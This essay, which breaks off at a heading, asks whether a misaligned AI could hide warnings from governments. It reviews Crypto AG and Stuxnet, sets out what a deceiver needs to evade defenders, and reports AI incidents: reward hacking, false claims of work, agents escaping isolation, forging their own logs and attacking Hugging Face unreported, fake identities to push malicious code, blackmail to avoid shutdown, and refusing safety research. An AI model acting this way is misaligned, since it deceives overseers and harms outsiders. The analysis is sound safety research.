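In the Crypto AG case, the channel carried every message accurately but let outsiders read it. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto, a Swiss company that made encryption machines. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read the traffic, and more than 120 countries bought the machines, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

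The scheme needed control of the supplier. The newspaper investigation that exposed the operation, reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that American intelligence and its German partners oversaw hiring, designed the technology, sabotaged the algorithms and directed sales. According to the BND's internal history, as reported in The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, the rigged algorithms had to be undetectable by ordinary statistical tests and, if found, look like human or implementation errors. Most of the company's employees didn't know who owned it.

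Suspicion grew for decades without ending the operation. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for almost a year, though he knew nothing about it. In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that American intelligence had influenced the company's machines. Crypto routinely dismissed such stories as "pure invention", according to the Crypto Museum. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but the Swiss government learned of it only in late 2019, according to a parliamentary inquiry reported by SecurityWeek. Journalists fully exposed the operation in February 2020 after obtaining a leaked 96-page CIA history, which the National Security Archive has described. By then the CIA had dissolved the company.

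The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines, so the CIA and BND could not read their traffic by rigging those machines.

As far as public accounts show, Crypto's owners read their customers' messages without altering them, so this is not a case of governments receiving false warnings. But reading a target's messages also makes deception easier, because the deceiver can see what the target believes. This made it safer for the British to lie to Berlin, and a misaligned system that handled a government's messages would have the same advantage even if it never altered them.

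### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that many experts attribute to the United States and Israel, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It is famous for showing the plant's operators false readings while it damaged their centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found that most accounts confuse two separate attacks.

The earlier attack, in circulation by 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then fed them in a loop to the plant's own control program, so both the control room screens and the automatic alarms received normal data. The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors and didn't replay recorded readings. It suspended the legitimate program, so the stored speed stopped updating and any screen that displayed it would have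 kept showing the last normal value, which would have looked right because a rotor normally runs at constant speed.

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, because false readings had to agree across several sensors. If the pressure at the product outlet had dropped while everything else seemed normal, an alarm would have sounded. The attackers also had to reach controllers with no internet connection, and their code probably arrived on laptops or USB sticks.

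The attackers could not control the sound of the centrifuges. In one version of the speed attack, a group of 164 centrifuges slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a stop and then sped up again. Langner thinks experienced staff would have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection. False readings also could not hide broken machines. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used international inspectors' reports to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 centrifuges then installed, so Iran had lost more centrifuges in a short time than the most it would normally lose in a year.

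But centrifuges often broke at Natanz, and a bad batch of parts could have explained the failures. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Iran may have spent months looking for a mechanical fault. The deception ended in 2010, when a small Belarusian antivirus company found the later version of Stuxnet, whose creators had given it conspicuous new ways to spread. Somebody had uploaded a sample of the earlier version to a public malware database in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

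### What a misaligned system would need

These three operations are famous because they worked, and deceptions that fail quickly are seldom written about. The three are therefore better evidence of what a deception requires than of how often one succeeds. Masterman credited "quite extraordinary good fortune" and warned that nobody should expect it again. To do something similar, a misaligned system would need access to the channel, a reason to corrupt it, knowledge of what defenders check, a consistent story across channels, and enough time.

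Access may be the easiest of these, since defenders grant it themselves when they install a system to summarise their intelligence, but they can also limit it. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI alignment and national security, says that AI systems for intelligence analysis work with restricted data, and that those for operational planning can't carry out decisions. It also expects growing pressure to relax such limits, because an analysis system is more useful with more data. A system at one step can corrupt only what passes through that step. The briefing software in the data-centre example could drop the grid company's report, but it couldn't stop the company from phoning a minister.

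It is harder to establish why an AI system would mislead defenders. The British, the CIA and Stuxnet's creators had clear goals and acted deliberately to achieve them. A misaligned system might have an objective that is wrong without being hostile. For example, if training rewarded a warning system whenever officials rated its briefings as useful, it might learn to leave out the kinds of alarming reports that usually turned out to be false alarms. It would then suppress some real warnings too, even without any plan to take over. But it would have no particular reason to do so during a takeover attempt, unless the system attempting the takeover shared its objective or knew that it omitted such reports. AI models have deceived people in experiments, but timing a deception to help a takeover requires much more than a tendency to deceive.

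CNAS adds that a misaligned system may look sound in testing because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour there. Such a system could keep working steadily towards the wrong aim, whereas ordinary mistakes often point in different directions.

An AI system inside the warning chain might learn a good deal about what defenders are checking from the questions they ask it. The British learned about German plans this way. If the Germans' instructions to an agent were full of questions about beach defences in the south-east, the British could infer that Germany was not planning to invade in the south-west. When such questions stopped, they could conclude that Germany had given up its invasion plans. Likewise, a chatbot could tell whether an official suspects a data centre by whether the official keeps asking about it. However, a system that sees only one official's questions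 wouldn't know what that official hears in conversation.

Staying consistent is probably the hardest part of the deception. The British needed a weekly committee even though they controlled all the agents, and they wasted opportunities because they feared that Germany had others. Copies of one AI model might find it easier to agree, since the same model will often give similar answers to similar questions. But each copy sees different documents and may not know what the others have reported. Unless the copies can communicate, or have all learned the same policy in training, one of them could mention the power surge that another had left out. Defenders who use models from several companies could also check a lie against reports from systems that have no part in it.

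An AI system might not need as much time as the British did. To earn Germany's trust, they had to give it a great deal of true information, though often nothing especially secret, and they weighed every disclosure against what they might gain later. A misaligned system would earn trust by doing its job, which wouldn't set back its plans. It would also run little risk of exposure while its reports were true. Once it started lying, the risk would add up, so a deception that had to last only a few weeks would be much easier to sustain than one that had to cover a long build-up. If each week brought a 1 per cent chance that somebody noticed a contradiction, the lie would have about a 96 per cent chance of lasting a month, but only a 35 per cent chance of lasting two years.

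A deceiver who is caught could also end up worse off than if they had never tried. Geist and Blumenthal note that a deception the enemy sees through is "worse than useless". If Germany had discovered that Britain controlled GARBO, his insistence on Calais would have been good evidence that Calais was not the target. Similarly, officials who discovered that their briefing software had hidden one data centre would know where to send the police. But they would also have to doubt everything else in its briefings, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Although the deceiver could no longer mislead them, they would lack some of the information they needed for a while.

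### Evidence outside the channel

The strongest objection is that corrupting a channel changes only the reports that pass through it, not the events they describe. An AI system acting on a large scale would need computers, which draw power and give off heat. If it needed weapons or factories, people would have to build, guard and deliver things. Technicians, neighbours, journalists and foreign governments would see some of this without relying on the corrupted system. Masterman's claim to control German espionage depended on Britain being cut off from the Continent. A modern democracy in peacetime is far less isolated, because millions of people carry cameras and are free to publish what they see.

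This objection defeats the idea that a misaligned system could hide everything from defenders for long. It is weaker against a deception that leaves events visible but explains them falsely. The Allies could not hide the invasion of Normandy, but on 9 June GARBO gave the German command a false account of its purpose, which they were inclined to accept. The staff at Natanz could count their broken centrifuges, but they had good reason to blame the machines. Even freely available evidence may go unused, as the satellite pictures of the Minab school's murals did.

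Outside witnesses also have to reach somebody who can act. If a grid engineer reports a strange surge and the duty officer asks an AI system whether it is important, the engineer's independent observation is being judged through the channel again. The objection is strongest when the witness can persuade a decision-maker directly, or when the evidence needs no interpretation, like soldiers in the street. Such evidence tends to come late, and earlier signs would mostly be among the security alerts that defenders already rely on software to sort.

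## Evidence on whether AI systems would deceive those they inform

Software that summarises a government's intelligence has the access it would need to mislead that government. The rejoinder's third premise also requires a reason to expect that the software would do so. The usual reason given starts with training, which can reward a system for appearing to succeed when it has not.

### Rewarding the appearance of success

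In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on human ratings. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like grasping an object, and training made the chosen behaviour more likely. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which raters preferred because it looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge, but they could do so only because they had noticed the problem.

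CNAS points out that the robot had no concept of deception. The ratings measured how things looked from one camera, so a wrong position scored well if it looked right from there.

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on what might happen if an AI system understood far more than its raters. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people judge its work through a camera. If training rewards the AI whenever the video shows the diamond, the AI can earn the reward either by keeping the diamond safe or by hanging a picture of it in front of the camera after a thief has taken it. Researchers now call the second method "measurement tampering", which means making a measurement look right without making the thing it measures right.

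An obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions honestly and then ask it whether the diamond is still there, but most of the report is about why this might fail. Trainers can grade an answer only when they know the truth themselves. Suppose they have 10,000 such cases, and the video is accurate in all of them. An AI that reports what it has worked out about the vault would get every case right, but so would an AI that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is wrong, which is when people most need the truth. Software that writes intelligence briefings could have the same problem if its trainers graded it only on facts that officials had been able to confirm.

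The robot had a very simple task and the vault was imaginary, but cheating has since become common in tests of real models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model in one analysis had tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. UK AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on the details of training, not just on raw ability. This is mildly encouraging, since developers choose how they train their models.

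A model that learns to cheat can also start misbehaving in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real ones. When the model learned to cheat, it also did much worse on all of Anthropic's misalignment tests. It sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do either. According to the article's headline, it hid its intentions 70 per cent of the time. The researchers had made cheating more likely by describing it, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

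CNAS also reports that, in the same research, standard safety training improved the model's behaviour on prompts similar to those used in that training but left it misaligned on other tasks. CNAS adds that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but did stop it from learning to misbehave more generally, apparently because it had not learned to treat cheating as breaking rules.

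### Why armed forces may face more of it

CNAS's *Off Target*, published in March 2026, argues that armed forces should treat misalignment separately from ordinary unreliability. A system that is merely unreliable should make fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable, but a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will find more of them. A misaligned system may also resist correction.

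CNAS illustrates this with an agent trained to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards, so nothing in training favored learning one over the other. CNAS compares this to a military system that is trained to win engagements and ignores whether winning them will escalate the war.

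Three features of military work could make misalignment more likely. War produces situations unlike anything in the training data, and the enemy tries to produce more of them. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that such text makes misaligned behaviour more likely. Finally, developers mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need them to keep secrets, deceive enemies and support the use of force. For example, briefing software would have to withhold a report from an official who lacks the right clearance, then show it to the next official, who has that clearance. A model trained to do this might learn the wrong rule for when to withhold information.

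The conflict with honesty training seems the most serious of these, because it arises in peacetime too. But CNAS acknowledges there has been little research on whether military settings change how models behave, so for now this is based on reasoning rather than measurements.

CNAS wants the government to hire alignment specialists, fund research that companies neglect, build realistic test environments and support independent evaluators. It also proposes exercises that assume the model is working against its operators. A team of people would get the same access as the model, such as the ability to read and send emails, and try to do harm without setting off the safeguards. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two developers and be able to verify how a model was trained without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

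Agencies should not penalise a developer because its model's written reasoning contains signs of misalignment. If they did, developers might train their models to leave those signs out, which could hide the problem without solving it.

CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency about military AI appropriate. But the Pentagon accepted in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and its understaffed office for responsible AI would probably struggle to run exercises like these.

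### False statements and suspected tests

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can therefore check whether a model told a user something that its own reasoning contradicts. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, released in August 2025, using conversations resembling real use. CNAS reports that GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done, while its reasoning showed otherwise. OpenAI reported this behaviour in 2.1 per cent of the answers GPT-5 gave after reasoning, compared with 4.8 per cent for its earlier model o3.

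This result is more useful than most because the conversations were not contrived. At the GPT-5 rate, an office that asked 1,000 questions a day would get about 21 such answers. But the falsehoods CNAS describes made poor or unfinished work look better than it was, and nothing suggests that they served a longer-term plan. The method can also miss cases, because it counts a false answer as deception only if the reasoning shows the deception.

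Tests are harder to interpret when a model suspects that it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated this suspicion more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with the suspicion, so some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

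Differences in how often models suspect they are being tested could distort safety comparisons. Suppose that two models misbehave in 10 per cent of the situations they take to be real, and never when they suspect a test. If the older model suspects 10 per cent of tests, it misbehaves in 9 per cent of all tests. If the newer model suspects 80 per cent, it misbehaves in 2 per cent. The newer model looks much safer, although both misbehave equally often in situations they take to be real.

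*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested whether a model could mislead people if it tried. In the study, 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had one with secret instructions to steer them towards a worse option, and a third had a manipulative assistant that also had a list of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, 35.8 per cent of people with the neutral assistant moved towards the harmful option, compared with 62.3 per cent of those with the manipulative one and 59.6 per cent of those whose assistant also had the tactics.

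Few people noticed the manipulation. As few as 8 per cent of those with the plain manipulative assistant reported signs such as an ulterior motive, compared with up to 29 per cent of those with the assistant that had the tactics. The tactics apparently made the manipulation easier to spot but no more effective, though each group had only about 40 people.

The assistants rarely needed to lie. In the financial conversations, diverting people's attention made up 23.1 per cent of the tactics the researchers counted, while fabricating information made up 3.9 per cent. This fits the earlier point that selecting true facts is safer for a deceiver than inventing false ones. But the researchers had told the assistants to manipulate people, so the experiment measures their ability to manipulate, not their inclination to do so. The participants were also making personal choices, often about feelings.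 A trained analyst with colleagues and other sources might be harder to steer.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The team confirmed no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part in the safety research.

### The OpenAI agents' message board

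In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents at once. Each agent had to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

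Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety lab Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Redwood Research and METR both published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

The agents had soon worked out the flags without solving the tasks. They thought the flags were useless because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. No such check existed, and submitting the flags would have earned them full marks, but they spent days looking for ways to fool it. The investigators think this also explains most of the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents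 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer, though an AI system did the counting and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully.

At least a fifth of the agents wrote about tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent succeeded, so that the transcript showed a false output or a command the computer had not run. All the false entries the investigators found were small trials.

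Where the investigators saw the agents' reasoning about these false entries, it was always about the scorer, not people. Searches of the transcripts found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. But the agents did mislead people who stood in their way. For example, some gave malicious files on Hugging Face harmless-sounding descriptions.

The agents' failure to report the attack may matter more to defenders. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack, and many wrote that it was outside their task or unethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Only three to six agents considered telling a human about the attack, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others that they had no user to tell.

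A warning system with no interest in a takeover could therefore still fail if it saw other AI systems misbehave but did not treat reporting them as part of its task. These agents are an imperfect comparison, because nobody had assigned them to watch for misconduct or told them whom to contact. A system explicitly instructed to report misconduct, and able to contact an official directly, might well do better.

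The agents also cooperated more than their instructions required. They divided up the work within hours, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain the behavior. Their cooperation makes it more plausible that copies of a model could coordinate a false story. But the agents coordinated in writing, which investigators could read afterwards.

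The investigators also depended on AI, because the transcripts were far too long for them to read. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over 1,000 pages. The investigators thought they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they feared this had made their picture too charitable. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. The rejoinder predicts that governments will be in this situation, and here it affected experts who already knew the danger.

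### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month AISI noticed unusual data leaving a computer it was using to test AI agents. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

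In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task, which errors in the instructions sometimes made look impossible by legitimate means.

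The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model carry on, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

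After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack continue. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence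 about the cause is indirect, since they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model and relied heavily on the model's own words.

If they are right, asking an AI system what it would do is a poor way to find out, and reading its reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring software would probably have missed a similar incident of its own, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. Briefing software that reasoned this way could decide that a surge in a data centre's power use was part of an exercise and leave it out of its briefing, and anyone who checked its reasoning would see what looked like an ordinary judgement.

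The problem was not confined to one model. In the replays, six of the seven models tested often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Attempts (per cent of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60 |
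| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32 |

Anthropic's newer models, such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did much better than Mythos 5, perhaps because Anthropic fixed much of the problem. But the newer models also mentioned far more often that they might be in a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of its runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also doubtful, because the model might have behaved better if it had thought the results it was getting were real. In 89 per cent of its runs it stated, correctly, that they were fabricated.

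### How far this is from the rejoinder's claim

No public case shows an AI system corrupting a state's warnings to gain power. The recorded cases differ from that in who was misled, and in what the deception was for:

| Case | Who was misled | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's false statements | Its users | To make an answer look better |
| OpenAI's agents | Mainly a scorer they had imagined | To pass a test |
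| Mythos 5 | A software maintainer | To finish a task |
| The manipulation experiment | Participants | To follow the researchers' instructions |
| The rejoinder's claim | Officials who rely on the system | To help a takeover |

The GPT-5 case most closely matches the relationship between a system and the people it informs, but GPT-5's falsehoods were the least ambitious. The agents in the two July incidents went much further, but mostly against outsiders and automated checks. They were also conspicuous. Mythos 5's internet traffic set off a security alert within days, and OpenAI's agents left more than a million entries on their message board. No system in these incidents showed the patience of Britain's wartime double agents.

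The incidents suggest that an AI system can deceive people without any particular interest in deception, as long as honesty would obstruct its objective. The uncertainty is then about which objectives AI systems will have. An agent whose only objective is to pass a test gains little by controlling a government, and it has no reason to cheat once the test ends. The rejoinder holds only if an AI system has an aim large and lasting enough for a takeover to serve it, and none of these incidents shows such an aim.

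Poor supervision also explains part of what happened. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have grouped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, whereas AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. In his view, the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. An intelligence agency could presumably supervise its software more closely, but it is harder to check a summary for omissions than to monitor an agent for attacks on other computers.

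### Artificial tests and missing cases

Sceptics reply that researchers find deception because they build situations designed to produce it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models worked in a simulated company where they could read employees' email. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that so many cues would seldom occur together in real life. CNAS notes that misbehaviour has so far been worse in experiments than in ordinary use. Outside of testing, AISI also saw no clear sign of conduct like Mythos 5's.

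This is a good reason not to treat a figure such as 60 per cent as a forecast. But artificial settings can distort results in either direction. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people, while one that detects signs of an alignment test may behave better than usual. The July incidents also had real victims, even though the tasks were tests. At least one case occurred outside testing. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, to pressure him into accepting code of its that he had rejected.

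The other answer to the sceptics is that successful deception leaves few cases to find. This is true, and good concealment can make a lack of cases uninformative, but it can't make that lack evidence of deception. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems already mislead the people they inform in serious ways. If investigators would have had a 90 per cent chance of discovering this by now, their failure to do so should lower the probability to about 1 per cent. If they would have had a 30 per cent chance, it should fall to about 7 per cent, and if they would have had no chance, it should stay at 10 per cent.

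So it matters how good the searches are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one of the largest. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, using automatic filters to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

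That is reassuring about break-ins, provided Claude reviewed the records of other Claude models accurately. It is much weaker evidence about slanted reporting, because the filters looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a briefing that leaves out one report need not contain any. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is also not a meaningful rate of misconduct, since most transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for a break-in.

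Anyone making the concealment argument also has to explain why no clumsier attempts have come to light. Models vary in ability and developers train them differently, so some should try to mislead their users and fail before others succeed. The incidents of 2026 might be early failures of this kind, although their targets and aims were different. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the people who investigated the OpenAI agents, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and it depends on models learning to hide their misconduct faster than people learn to detect it. The rise in test awareness gives it some support, because a clean test record will become weaker evidence of safety if newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

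## How people handle a machine's errors

A system gains little by misleading its users if they notice in time, so the rejoinder's fourth premise is that people who rely on AI channels would often fail to notice. Nobody can test this on a real government, but psychologists have studied for more than thirty years how people respond when a usually reliable machine makes a mistake, often using simulated cockpits and medical tasks.

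Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It can lead a person to make an omission error, by failing to act because the system raised no alert, or a commission error, by acting on a wrong alert or recommendation. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is correct or known to be reliable.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest reason people check a machine's answers less is to save effort. Checking an answer can take as long as working it out by hand, in which case the machine saves no time. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, checking less may be sensible. It becomes a bias when people check less than the machine's accuracy justifies.

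The psychologist Linda Skitka gave several other reasons in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). People often treat a computer as an authority and assume it is cleverer than they are. They also feel less responsible for a task and work less hard at it when they share it. For example, people clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone, and something similar seems to happen when they share a task with a computer.

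Deference to a machine can affect a whole institution. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how faulty accounting software at the British Post Office, which contained no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence of faults, the people who relied on the software's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong.

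A good track record makes people worse at handling a machine's errors. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving software and wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls. A few weeks later, a driver who was watching a film died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) describes experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed.

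A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

In 1999 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. On 100 occasions they had to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone.

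Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Neither group received a prompt for these events, so the difference came from having an aid the rest of the time. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65 per cent), and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

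Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An organisation that judged the aid by this average would keep it. That would be right if all events mattered equally, but a warning system exists for the few that matter far more than the rest.

The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability, so excessive faith in it does not explain why they relied on it too much. On average, they thought it announced only 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

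Skitka also tested whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They knew how reliable each source was, and most chose the more reliable one. The group did not favor the computer overall. This suggests that the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges.

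That is fairly good news for defenders. If officials see an independent report alongside the AI system's version, they may weigh the two sensibly. But the independent report has to exist and reach them by a route the AI system does not control.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, though they wrote afterwards that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to remember seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Honest officials could therefore tell an inquiry into a missed warning that they had checked when they had not.

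### Why silence is harder to check

Omission errors matter most for missed warnings because silence, unlike the false report about the Chinese ship, gives people no claim to check. A system that stays silent can also leave defenders worse off than having no system at all. In the 1999 experiment, students with an aid caught 59 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. If a misaligned system withholds a warning, defenders get no alert and have also been watching less closely than they would have without the system. This comparison applies only where people could have watched everything themselves, as the students could. An office that receives a million messages a day would miss most of them without software.

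In medicine, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. People are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. All three conditions could easily apply to a duty officer at the end of a night shift.

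The evidence on workload is mixed, though. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of errors in prescriptions. People missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on some of its wrong alerts, but interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference. When the software's alerts were correct, people made far fewer prescribing errors, so removing it would also have done harm.

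### A little knowledge of AI

These experiments mostly used simple warning systems and people from one country or profession. But Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After they answered, they usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

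Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with slight experience trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

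The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who changes less often avoids some bad advice but also misses some good advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so accepting help was often reasonable. The expert end of the curve is also uncertain, since only 25 people answered both of the study's questions about AI correctly.

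### West Point cadets and the public

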